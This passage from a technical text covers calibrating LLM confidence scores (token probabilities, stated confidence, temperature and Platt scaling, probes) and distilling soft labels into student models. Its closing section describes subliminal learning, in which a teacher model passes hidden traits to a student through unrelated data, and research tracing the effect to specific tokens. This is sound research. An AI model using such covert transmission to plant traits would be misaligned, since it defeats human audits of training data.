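For questions with a right answer, we can compare confidence scores by how well they predict whether the model is correct. Such studies have reached conflicting conclusions. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that stated probabilities worked better than estimates from sampling, while Xiong and colleagues got better results from agreement among samples than from stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the conflict arises partly from the prompt in which researchers read the token probabilities.

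Kim and Kang asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for their best guess at questions from four datasets, and for the probability that each guess was correct. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. They then kept the answers, stated confidences and correctness marks fixed, and changed only how they calculated the token score. This score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

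They first calculated the score after the bare question followed by "Answer:". Then they calculated it after the prompt that had produced the answer, in which the reply begins with "Guess:". The averages over the 20 combinations were:

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

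Stated confidence ranked the answers better than the token score from the bare question, but worse than the token score from the original prompt. Using the original prompt instead of the bare question improved the token score's AUROC in all 20 combinations, which rescaling the score could not have done.

The token score's ECE was almost the same with both prompts, but the errors were in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average token score was only 0.149, below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, the average was 0.732, above the accuracy in all 20. Which prompt gave better calibration therefore depended on how hard the questions were. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of those where it got fewer than half right.

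In individual combinations, the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of method. With the bare question, the average absolute difference in ECE between stated confidence and the token score was 0.304, and changing the prompt moved that difference by 0.287 on average. Changing the prompt reversed which method had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations, and which had the better AUROC in 8, or 13 including reversals that could be due to chance. Using a different formula to estimate ECE moved the ECE difference between methods by at most 0.027.

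Kim and Kang changed the prompt one step at a time to find the cause. Moving the word "Answer:" from the prompt to the start of the reply made little difference. Adding an instruction to reply with a short guess had the largest effect. It removed stated confidence's average advantage in AUROC, even though the new prompt didn't mention confidence. This is probably because a model without the instruction might begin with a full sentence, so a bare answer gets a low probability even when the sentence would go on to name it. Rescaling the probabilities of option letters has the same problem, because it discards the probability of other ways to begin the reply.

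After the original prompt, models also give higher token scores to answers generated from that prompt than to other answers. Kim and Kang generated a second set of answers from the same models with the short-guess instruction. The two sets had almost equal token scores after the bare question, but after the original prompt, the answers generated from it scored 0.187 higher on average. Generating answers with one prompt and scoring them with another therefore partly measures the mismatch between the prompts.

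Kim and Kang found weaknesses in stated confidence by placing other answers after "Guess:" and letting the model add only the probability. The models gave similar probabilities to correct answers and to plausible wrong ones from another model, and tended to be more confident in their own wrong answers.

The shift in the comparison also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, and was weaker in base models. The main experiment used short written answers. The effect could well be smaller with option letters and a prompt that asks for a single letter, because that format leaves less room for other wordings. The results are a clear reason to read log-probabilities in the same prompt that produced the answer, and to report that prompt.

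### Which method for which quantity

The coin, survey and airport examples all show token probabilities or single choices that are too concentrated to describe chance or human opinion. They give little evidence of how well the same numbers predict a model's next answer or its mistakes. The best method depends on which of the four quantities we want to estimate.

| Quantity | Most suitable method | What to check |
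|---|---|---|
| Answer distribution, one-letter replies | Token probabilities | That written answers match the first token |
| Answer distribution, after reasoning | Repeated sampling | That the prompt and settings match the deployed system |
| Correctness probability | Depends on the model and the questions | ECE and AUROC on questions with known answers |
| Event probability | Verbalised distribution | Recorded outcomes |
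| Population spread | Verbalised distribution, with real answers to similar questions in the prompt | Distance from real answers, compared with a uniform guess |

Token probabilities give the model's answer distribution exactly when it answers immediately, and repeated sampling estimates it in all other cases. A verbalised distribution is a poor substitute, since even its top answer often differs from the answer the model gives.

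Among instruction-tuned models, the verbalised distribution has the best record for estimating event probabilities and the population spread, but it can be only slightly better than a uniform guess. Token probabilities can still be useful if there is data to rescale them. Rescaling improved GPT-4's result from 0.550 to 0.273, but it doesn't always work, and Llama 3 improved much less.

No method is generally best at estimating the probability that an answer is correct. In Kim and Kang's results, the token score had a lower average ECE than stated confidence with both prompts, but ranked the answers better with only one. Reasoning also changes which method does better, because it can make the probability of the final letter nearly useless for finding errors while agreement among samples improves. An overall ranking that averaged these cases would depend mainly on which models, prompts and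 measures it included.

Running the comparison on one's own questions is cheaper than relying on such a table. Kim and Kang's design is a good model, because they marked one set of answers once and calculated every score for those answers. At the prices above, running all three methods on 500 questions with GPT-5.2 would cost about $5 without reasoning. With reasoning, a verbalised distribution and thirty samples for each question would cost about $113.

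## Correcting the estimates with labelled examples

If we have labelled a few hundred questions to compare the methods, we can use the same questions to correct the probabilities. We fit a simple function that brings the model's probabilities closer to the labels, then apply it to the model's probabilities on new questions, without changing the model.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by T before the softmax, just as a sampling temperature does, but we choose T to fit the labels. With T = 2, the running example's probabilities for A to D change from 0.667, 0.245, 0.055 and 0.033 to 0.473, 0.287, 0.135 and 0.105.

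If we have only the probabilities, we can raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to one. This gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. For T = 2, it means taking the square root of each probability before rescaling. Khan and Misri (2026) use this method in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*.

To choose T, we try a range of values and keep the one with the lowest log loss, the average of −ln p for the correct option. Suppose the model gives the same four probabilities on 100 questions, and A is correct on 47 of them, B on 29, C on 14 and D on 10:

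| T | Probability of A | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.345 |
| 1.5 | 0.544 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 1.220 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 1.237 |

The best value is 2. A fitted temperature above 1 means that the model was overconfident, and one below 1 that it was underconfident.

Some researchers instead choose the T that minimises expected calibration error (ECE). *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports T = 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on questions with two options. This temperature lowers the probability of an option whose logit is 3.3 higher than the other's from 0.964 to 0.731. ECE usually assesses only the probability of the most likely option, so log loss is the safer choice for soft labels.

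### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling corrects a single confidence, c, using a record of which answers were right. It fits a logistic regression with a slope a and an intercept b:

corrected confidence = σ(a · ln(c / (1 − c)) + b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The method assumes that two numbers, a and b, can describe the relation between confidence and accuracy. Khan and Misri applied it to Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. On questions with twelve options, they found a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, which turns a confidence of 0.999 into 0.78. Laya was right on 72% of those questions.

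The intercept matters when a model states high confidence but is usually wrong. Temperature scaling sets the intercept b to zero, so a confidence above one half stays above one half at any temperature. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested this on the stated confidences of 11 small models. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. Temperature scaling doesn't have this limit when it is applied to a full distribution over four options, because a high temperature can bring the leading option's probability down to 0.25.

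Isotonic regression assumes only that higher confidence never means lower accuracy. It starts from the accuracy at each level of confidence and merges neighbouring levels when the higher one is less accurate. Suppose equally many answers have confidences of 70% and 80%, and 65% of the first group and 55% of the second are right. Both groups then get a corrected confidence of 60%. *Pinocchio* (2026) notes that the method can correct errors that don't follow an S-shaped curve.

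Isotonic regression can merge different confidences into one value, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's experiments, it reduced about 20 distinct confidences to 5 on average. It also fits noise easily. Khan and Misri's isotonic curves had an average ECE of 0.000 on the questions used to fit them and 0.108 on other questions, so we need to test a correction on questions we didn't use to fit it.

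Studies disagree about which method is best. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, often got the largest improvements from isotonic regression, while *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that Platt scaling was consistently better.

Neither method produces a soft label directly. If Platt scaling lowers A from 0.667 to 0.500, we still have to divide the other 0.500 among B, C and D. Keeping their proportions gives 0.368, 0.082 and 0.050, but the fit provides no evidence for those proportions. We can also fit one isotonic curve per option and rescale the results to sum to one.

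### Stated probabilities and the repeated softmax

A model that writes "A 70%, B 20%, C 5%, D 5%" gives probabilities, but temperature scaling expects logits. Treating the stated figures as logits applies a softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) show in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* that this flattens the distribution. The figures above become 0.377, 0.229, 0.197 and 0.197. A stated 100% for A would become only 0.475, or 0.044 if there were 60 options.

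Fitting a temperature afterwards doesn't fully undo the effect of the second softmax. On a set of film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident, but the second softmax flattened them so much that the fitted temperature was 0.31. Applied to our example, that temperature gives 0.692, 0.138, 0.085 and 0.085. A is almost back to its original 70%, but B is about a third lower than it was originally, and C and D are each 70% higher.

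The logarithms of the stated probabilities can stand in for the logits. Here they are −0.357, −1.609, −2.996 and −2.996. With T = 1, the softmax returns the stated distribution, and with T = 2 it gives 0.483, 0.258, 0.129 and 0.129.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three models. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet, with T fitted on 2,000 to 5,000 labelled examples, were:

| Task | Options | T | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
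|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.64 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.83 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 2.106 | 2.301 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 60 | 1.67 | 0.111 | 0.078 | 2.762 | 1.806 |

The same model needed sharper probabilities on two tasks and flatter ones on the third. On the emotions task, ECE improved but log loss got worse. Sharpening made the leading option's confidence more accurate, but it also lowered the small probabilities of other options, one of which was sometimes correct. A soft label includes those small probabilities, so judging the correction by ECE alone would be misleading.

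### Zeros and coarse steps in sampled shares

We can also take the logarithms of shares from repeated sampling, unless an option never appeared. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and raising zero to the power 1/T leaves it at zero. The earlier batch of twenty replies had fourteen As, five Bs, one C and no D. With T = 2, the result depends on what we do about D first:

| Treatment of the zero | A | B | C | D |
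|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0.536 | 0.320 | 0.143 | 0 |
| Replace it with 0.001 | 0.526 | 0.314 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| Add one to every count | 0.443 | 0.280 | 0.162 | 0.114 |

Adding one to every count comes closest to the 0.473, 0.287, 0.135 and 0.105 that we get from the logits.

The fitted temperature also depends on the value used to replace probabilities of zero. Laya's probabilities were rounded to four decimals, so many were exactly zero. When Khan and Misri replaced the zeros with 0.000000001, the fitted temperature for the twelve-option questions was 4.20. With 0.00005, it was 2.25. The calibration error after correction was almost the same, because the fit compensated for the replacement value, but a temperature fitted with one value would be wrong for the other.

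A share based on few replies can take only a few values, which also limits the fit. If we ask each question five times, every question with five identical answers has the same share, so no function of that share can separate the easy ones from the hard ones. We should also use the same number of replies when fitting the correction and when applying it. Five identical answers are weaker evidence than thirty, so a correction fitted on thirty replies would leave shares from five replies too confident.

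### How many labels it takes

Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels because it has only one parameter. Khan and Misri found that reducing calibration error by more than about a third took 10 labels per group of similar questions with temperature scaling, 20 with Platt scaling and 80 with isotonic regression. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling had the lowest average ECE, at 0.046 compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. Their questions were synthetic, and another language model supplied the labels.

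Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024), in *Label with Confidence*, used human labels for 12 yes-or-no tasks in classifying products. They corrected the logits of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Labels from the task | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| None, uncorrected | 0.070 |
| None, labels from similar tasks | 0.068 |
| 20 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.044 |
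| 100 | 0.038 |

The figures for 20 to 100 labels are slightly optimistic, because each is the best of several combinations of fitting and sampling methods. Labels from other tasks barely helped. Ma and colleagues also found that 50 labels substantially improved the token probabilities of answers to maths problems. Harder problems needed fewer labels, because a small random sample of easy problems contains few confident mistakes to learn from.

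Checking a correction takes more labels than fitting it. With few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. In Khan and Misri's simulations, this chance error could reach 0.20 with 25 questions and 0.05 with 681. Fifty labels may therefore be enough to improve the probabilities, but not to show that they are now accurate. Guaranteeing a maximum error rate is even harder. Shen used 200 labels to look for a confidence threshold above which, with 95% certainty, at most 20% of answers would be wrong. Only 3 of 22 combinations of model and dataset had such a threshold, and none had one when the limit was 10%.

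### When rescaling fails

A single temperature never changes the ranking of the options, so it can't correct a model that favours the wrong option, as Llama 3 seems to have done on the survey questions.

Temperature scaling usually changes the ranking of answers from different questions only slightly. It is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged only when there are two options, although *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes AUROC as unaffected. With four options, for example, if one question has probabilities 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, and another has 0.58, 0.40, 0.01 and 0.01, then T = 2 changes the leading probabilities to 0.419 and 0.478, so the second answer now ranks higher. Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the ranking, so it can't improve the AUROC of a model like Gemma 3 12B, which was right on 89% of Shen's science questions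 but had an AUROC of 0.509, close to chance.

A single temperature can also be wrong for every group of questions in a mixed set. Laya was underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 on those with twelve. Before any correction, these errors partly cancelled, and overall ECE was 0.073. Fitting one temperature to the whole set raised it to 0.173, while fitting a separate temperature to each group lowered it to 0.039. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes the same remedy for Platt scaling, fitting it separately to each cluster of similar examples.

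The correction also depends on what the labels represent. Suppose that, for each comment in a set, 70% of annotators choose the label "offensive". The majority label is then always "offensive", and if the model already gives that label the highest probability, fitting to the majority label pushes the probability towards 1. Fitting to the annotators' shares instead brings it to 0.7. The loss for each comment is then −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i and pᵢ is the corrected probability of that label.

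In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured this difference on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human judgements. For small BERT models, temperatures fitted to the human shares were about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as those fitted to single labels. On one dataset, the higher temperature improved DistilBERT's Brier score against the human shares from 0.302 to 0.169. Some of this gain probably comes from the choice of questions, because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different questions and the test questions were unusually ambiguous. The higher temperature also reduced ECE from 0.241 to 0.041 when the majority label counted as correct, and the difference between the two kinds of label can't explain that reduction.

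Corrections often fail when the new questions are easier or harder than the labelled ones. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic curves for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, where it was right 82% and 35% of the time. The curve from the easy set lowered ECE on the hard set by 0.209, but only to about 0.41. The curve from the hard set raised ECE on the easy set by 0.189, because it reduced confidence too much. The curve for a Qwen model raised Llama's ECE on the easy set even more, by 0.458. Difficulty isn't the only thing that matters, so the labelled questions should come from the same source as the new questions, and be answered by the same model with the same prompt.

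### Linear probes on hidden states

Anyone with access to a model's weights can fit a correction that uses its hidden states (activations). Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues did this in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (December 2025) for models that decide which of two replies is better. Their linear probe estimates the probability that a verdict is right from a learned weighted sum of the activations in a middle layer at the last token. They trained it on 4,000 verdicts marked right or wrong, with the Brier score as the loss.

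The table gives the ECE of two judges. The first test used questions from the same collection as the training data, and the other two used new collections.

| Test | Judge | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Correctness | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
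| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe needs one verdict instead of ten, and it was the best calibrated method on the first two tests. On RewardBench, where these judges are right about nine times in ten, its confidence estimates were too low. Radharapu and colleagues consider low estimates useful where mistakes have serious consequences, but they are also the usual problem when a correction is applied to easier questions than those used to fit it.

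The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on 4,000 labels while the other scores were not corrected using labels. On JudgeBench, the probe ranked verdicts only slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.712 against 0.692 for Qwen 32B and 0.581 against 0.580 for Llama 70B. Much of its advantage in ECE may come from the labels, and Platt scaling of the stated confidences on the same verdicts might achieve a similar result.

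Probes are more useful when a model's stated confidence leaves out information that its hidden states contain, as in the small Gemma model that Cacioli studied. Rescaling the stated confidence could not recover that information. Someone with the weights and a few thousand labels can test for this by comparing the probe with the Platt-scaled confidence on the same held-out questions. The probe may need retraining whenever the model changes.

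## Training another model on the estimated distributions

Once we have a distribution for each question, we can train another model, the student, to give similar probabilities when it sees the question. The student is often smaller than the teacher, the model whose distributions we estimated, and needs less compute to run. This method is now known as distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to replace a cumbersome set of models with a single one, and they credit Caruana and collaborators with discovering earlier that such compression works.

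### The loss and its gradient

Let pₖ be the probability that the label gives to option k, and qₖ the student's probability for the same option. The soft-label cross-entropy is

L = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

With a hard label, the loss reduces to −ln q, where q is the student's probability for the labelled option. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the label's, and this minimum is the label's entropy. In the running example, where A to D have probabilities 0.667, 0.245, 0.055 and 0.033, the minimum is 0.887. Some papers subtract the label's entropy from the loss, which gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose minimum is zero. Both versions train the student in the same way.

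Training works by changing the student's logits, zₖ. Since ln qₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and the label's probabilities sum to one, the gradient is

∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

Each training step moves the logits in the opposite direction to the gradient, so it raises the logit of any option to which the student gives too little probability. Suppose an untrained student gives every option 0.25:

| Label | Gradient for A | B | C | D |
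|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | −0.417 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.217 |
| Hard label A | −0.750 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Hard label B | 0.250 | −0.750 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Hard label C | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.750 | 0.250 |
| Hard label D | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.750 |

The soft label leaves B's logit almost unchanged, because the student's probability of 0.25 for B is already about right. The hard label A lowers B's logit as much as those of C and D, although B is far more plausible. A soft label with high entropy therefore carries more information per example than a hard one, and a student can often learn from fewer examples.

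### Drawing one label at random

We can also draw a single hard label from the distribution, choosing A with probability 0.667, B with probability 0.245 and so on. Weighting the four hard-label rows of the table by these probabilities gives exactly the soft-label row. For A, the sum is 0.667 × (−0.750) + 0.333 × 0.250 = −0.417. A randomly drawn label therefore pushes the student in the right direction on average. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this in general and calculate the cost in extra variance:

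E‖q − e‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Here e is the drawn label, written as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The extra variance is 1 − 0.509 = 0.491 in the running example. It would be zero if the teacher were certain, and 0.75 if all four options were equally likely. Averaging n independent draws divides the extra variance by n, so it falls to 0.016 with the shares from 30 sampled replies.

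This result doesn't apply when the label is always the most probable option. The label is then A every time, so the average gradient for A is −0.750 instead of −0.417, and the student learns to give A a probability of 1. Using the majority answer from many sampled replies as the label has the same effect, and the label is A more often when more replies are sampled.

### How errors in the labels reach the student

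If a student can't tell similar questions apart, it minimises the loss by giving them all the average of their labels. Random errors cancel in this average, but an error shared by every question remains. The table shows the typical error in the student's probability for A after training on many questions like the example. The target is the teacher's answer distribution at temperature 1.

| Label for each question | Average label for A | Error, 100 questions | Error, 10,000 questions |
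|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the option tokens | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| One reply at temperature 1 | 0.667 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Shares of 30 replies at temperature 1 | 0.667 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| One reply at temperature 0.7 | 0.780 | 0.121 | 0.114 |
| Shares of five replies, adding one to every count | 0.482 | 0.186 | 0.185 |
| Stated 70% | 0.700 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Most probable option only | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

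When the total number of sampled replies is fixed, asking many questions once is therefore usually better than asking a few questions many times. A single reply is a poor estimate of the distribution for its question, but one reply to each of 10,000 questions trains the student almost as well as the exact distributions would. The model's stated probability of 70% is the better label for up to about 200 similar questions, and sampled replies are better beyond that.

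Smoothing the counts does more harm than good here. A zero in the label adds nothing to the cross-entropy, because its term is 0 · ln q = 0. The loss would be infinite only if the student assigned zero probability to an option with nonzero probability in the label, and a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

Errors that vary between questions partly cancel. A teacher that rounds to the nearest 5% raises some probabilities and lowers others, so rounding alone may do little damage over a varied set of questions. A teacher that writes "95%" for nearly everything makes the same error throughout, so its errors don't cancel. Shuffling the options separately for each question reduces the damage from a preference for the letter A and requires no extra replies.

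For the same reason, a single chain of thought is more useful for training than for estimating one question's distribution. In the earlier two-option example, each readout is 0.99 or 0.01, far from the true 0.696, but across many such questions, with one randomly sampled chain each, the readouts average 0.696. This doesn't hold for chains written at temperature zero.

The softmax and the sampled replies estimate the teacher's answer distribution, so even they can be biased if the student should learn how likely each option is to be correct. Suppose a teacher answers A 90% of the time on questions where A is right 70% of the time. Its sampled labels for A average 0.9 however many we collect, so we would have to correct them with labelled examples before training. Hard labels from verified answers avoid this bias because they average 0.7. Similarly, if the student should learn how a population's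 answers are spread, one randomly chosen annotator's vote per question is an unbiased label.

### Redrawing labels during training

A large network trained on the same labels for many epochs (passes through the data) may memorise each label, including its random error, instead of averaging out the errors across similar questions.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested ways to deliver noisy labels, using human votes on what small photographs show. They trained an image classifier on 8,000 photographs and compared its predictions on 2,000 others with the full set of human votes. To imitate sparse data, they drew between 5 and 50 votes for each photograph. One classifier learned from the shares as soft labels, another from a hard label redrawn from those shares at every epoch, and a third from the individual votes in turn, one per epoch. The table gives the cross-entropy against the full human votes,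 so lower is better:

| Votes per photograph | Soft labels | Redrawn hard labels | Votes in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

The hard labels did better than the soft labels in every row and in a variant that used the votes in a different order. None of these 12 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but five runs per setting were too few for any of them to do so. The soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that chance differences between runs are nearly as large as the difference between hard and soft labels.

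The variance formula doesn't explain why hard labels would perform better. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that training on hard labels led to flatter solutions, in which small changes to the network's weights raise the loss less. The advantage of hard labels also tended to be larger where the sparse votes were further from the full votes, although the correlation was weak. Perhaps changing the label at every epoch makes it harder for the classifier to memorise the errors in a small sample, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

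With the full votes, soft labels and redrawn hard labels gave similar results, 0.510 and 0.505. Training on the majority label alone gave 0.728, but accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than with soft labels, so it mainly made the predicted probabilities worse.

The clearest result is that redrawing more often lowered the cross-entropy, which was 0.503 with a new draw at every epoch, 0.546 every 5 epochs, 0.605 every 10 and 0.669 every 50. Redrawing at every epoch was best in all five runs. Someone with 20 sampled replies per question should therefore keep all of them and train either on the share of replies choosing each option or on a different reply at each epoch, because reusing one reply throughout wastes most of the information.

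These experiments used one set of images and one type of small network. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh suggest also redrawing labels from a teacher model's probabilities, but they didn't test this. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compares soft labels with single hard labels for human votes on both text and images. The soft labels brought the students closer to the spread of human votes without reducing accuracy. Students trained on hard labels started to overfit earlier.

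Hard labels can also help when the student writes long texts. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* that mixing hard and soft labels for each token produced better students than soft labels alone, although the students matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's own texts. They attribute the gain to fewer errors building up as the student continues from its own earlier tokens. This reason for mixing doesn't apply to a student that answers with a single letter, because it has no earlier tokens of its own.

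### Token probabilities as labels

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses option-token probabilities to train one language model on another. When a phone's language model has learned a user's habits and needs replacing, the old model serves as the teacher and the newer model as the student. In one task, the models choose one of 15 tags for a film from its description. The teacher reads each stored description once, and a softmax over the logits of the 15 tags' first tokens gives the soft label. The student is trained to minimise the KL divergence from these labels.

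The 15 tags all start with different tokens in both models' vocabularies. When labels share a first token, the system instead uses the first position where their tokens differ. Using tag probabilities avoids having to match the two vocabularies, which differ in size and numbering.

Chen and colleagues tested the students on films that the users had tagged themselves. These are the average accuracies for 19 users:

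| Old and new model | New model without the user's habits | Trained on the teacher's top tag | Trained on all 15 probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 38.9% | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 46.7% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 43.3% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Training on the full distribution instead of only the top tag improved the students' accuracy by about two to three percentage points. Most users had fewer than 100 stored descriptions for training, so the extra information in each soft label was probably important. The teacher had also learned from the user's own tags for the same films, which made its probabilities unusually informative. The comparison doesn't include training on a randomly drawn tag, and it measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the students' probabilities were calibrated.

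### Stated confidence as labels

When the teacher's token probabilities are not available, its stated confidence can be used to make the training labels. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked GPT-5-nano to rate texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness and formality, and to state the probability that each rating was within a set distance of the human rating. They divided the scale into ten classes, or eleven for one dataset. They assigned the stated confidence to the class containing the rating and divided the remaining probability among the other classes. With ten classes and an equal split, a rating of 72 with 80% confidence would give 0.80 to the class for the 70s and about 0.022 to each of the other nine.

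They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on these labels for 30 epochs. The table shows the average results over nine datasets, along with their results for Platt scaling fitted to human ratings:

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, as stated | 0.403 | 0.376 |
| BERT student | 0.228 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5-nano after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.161 |

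The student was better calibrated than its teacher on all nine datasets. Averaging can explain this. Suppose GPT-5-nano places half of a group of similar texts in the 70s and half in the 80s, with 80% confidence each time. A student that can't tell these texts apart learns a probability of (0.80 + 0.022) / 2 = 0.41 for each of those two classes. Its confidence then reflects the teacher's inconsistency as well as the stated 80%. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute part of the improvement to averaging over noisy labels.

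Hard labels would have a similar effect, since the student would learn 0.5 for each class. Wang and colleagues don't compare their student with a BERT trained on the ratings alone, so we can't tell how much the stated confidences contributed. Sharing the remaining probability equally also ignores the order of the scale. If the rating of 72 is wrong, the human rating is more likely to be in the 60s than below 10.

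The student's Brier score of 0.248 is barely better than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. Platt scaling did much better on both measures, though it needed 1,000 human-rated texts per dataset. Wang and colleagues object that it makes the confidences nearly identical, so they no longer help to pick out errors. That is a real drawback, but Platt scaling still has a much better Brier score in their own results. When that many human ratings are available, it makes sense to correct the confidences before using them as labels.

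If only the student model's accuracy matters, the teacher doesn't have to provide probabilities. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 to list every plausible category for a text. The student's training labels start as equal probabilities for the listed categories. Training then repeatedly replaces them with the student's own predictions, rescaled to sum to 1 over the list. For example, if the list contains A and B and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.2, the new label gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

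On a task with six types of question, this student was 87.8% accurate, compared with 82.3% when the list came from 40 sampled replies. One reason is that the requested lists contained the right category more often (89.1% versus 84.3%). But the labels increasingly reflect the student's own predictions, so there is little reason to expect its probabilities to be calibrated.

### Probability vectors in regression

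Full verbalised distributions have an advantage over hard labels in a related use, where the labels go directly into a statistical analysis instead of training a student. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B state a probability for every category of each text, then compared regressions on these probabilities with regressions on the most probable category alone. They used three datasets. One regression estimates how the share of opinionated sentences differs between partisan and centrist news outlets, and the other two datasets cover hate speech and protests.

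They ran the regressions both with and without human correction. To correct the labels, people check a random sample of the texts, and each text then gets the value

g + (s / π) · (y − g)

Here g is the model's label for a category, y is 1 if the human label is that category and 0 otherwise, s is 1 if someone checked the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability of a check. Suppose people check one text in ten, and the model gives "hate speech" a probability of 0.7. If the human label is also hate speech, the corrected value is 0.7 for an unchecked text and 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.7 for a checked one. The average is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 1, which equals the human label. The average equals the human label for any g, so the correction removes the bias from both soft and hard labels.

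The remaining random error depends on how far g is from y. If humans label 70% of texts like this one as hate speech, the average squared gap between g and y is 0.21 for a soft label of 0.7 and 0.30 for a hard label of 1.

Without human correction, the probabilities gave more accurate regression coefficients than hard labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-32B's hard labels did better on all three datasets. With correction, the probabilities gave more accurate coefficients in all nine combinations. They reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% with the formula above, and by 0.6% to 4.1% with a second version that first uses the human labels to learn a better g. At the smaller budgets tested, researchers could reach the same accuracy with about 6% to 12% fewer human labels on the news and protest datasets, but the savings on hate speech were smaller and in one case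 close to zero.

The stated probabilities were also closer than the hard labels to the spread of human votes in all six combinations that had repeated votes.

These results match the reasoning about bias and noise. The extra information in the probabilities is useful once human labels have been used to remove the systematic error, but without that correction a soft label can be worse than the hard label from the same reply. The results don't show that soft labels produce better student models, because a regression estimates a few coefficients and doesn't learn to label new texts.

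### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Soft labels can pass on traits of the teacher that have nothing to do with the task. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) builds on an experiment that Cloud, Le and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026. In that experiment, a teacher that preferred a certain animal generated data with no reference to it, and a student trained on the data acquired the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites later work that traced the effect to a small set of tokens, at positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect.

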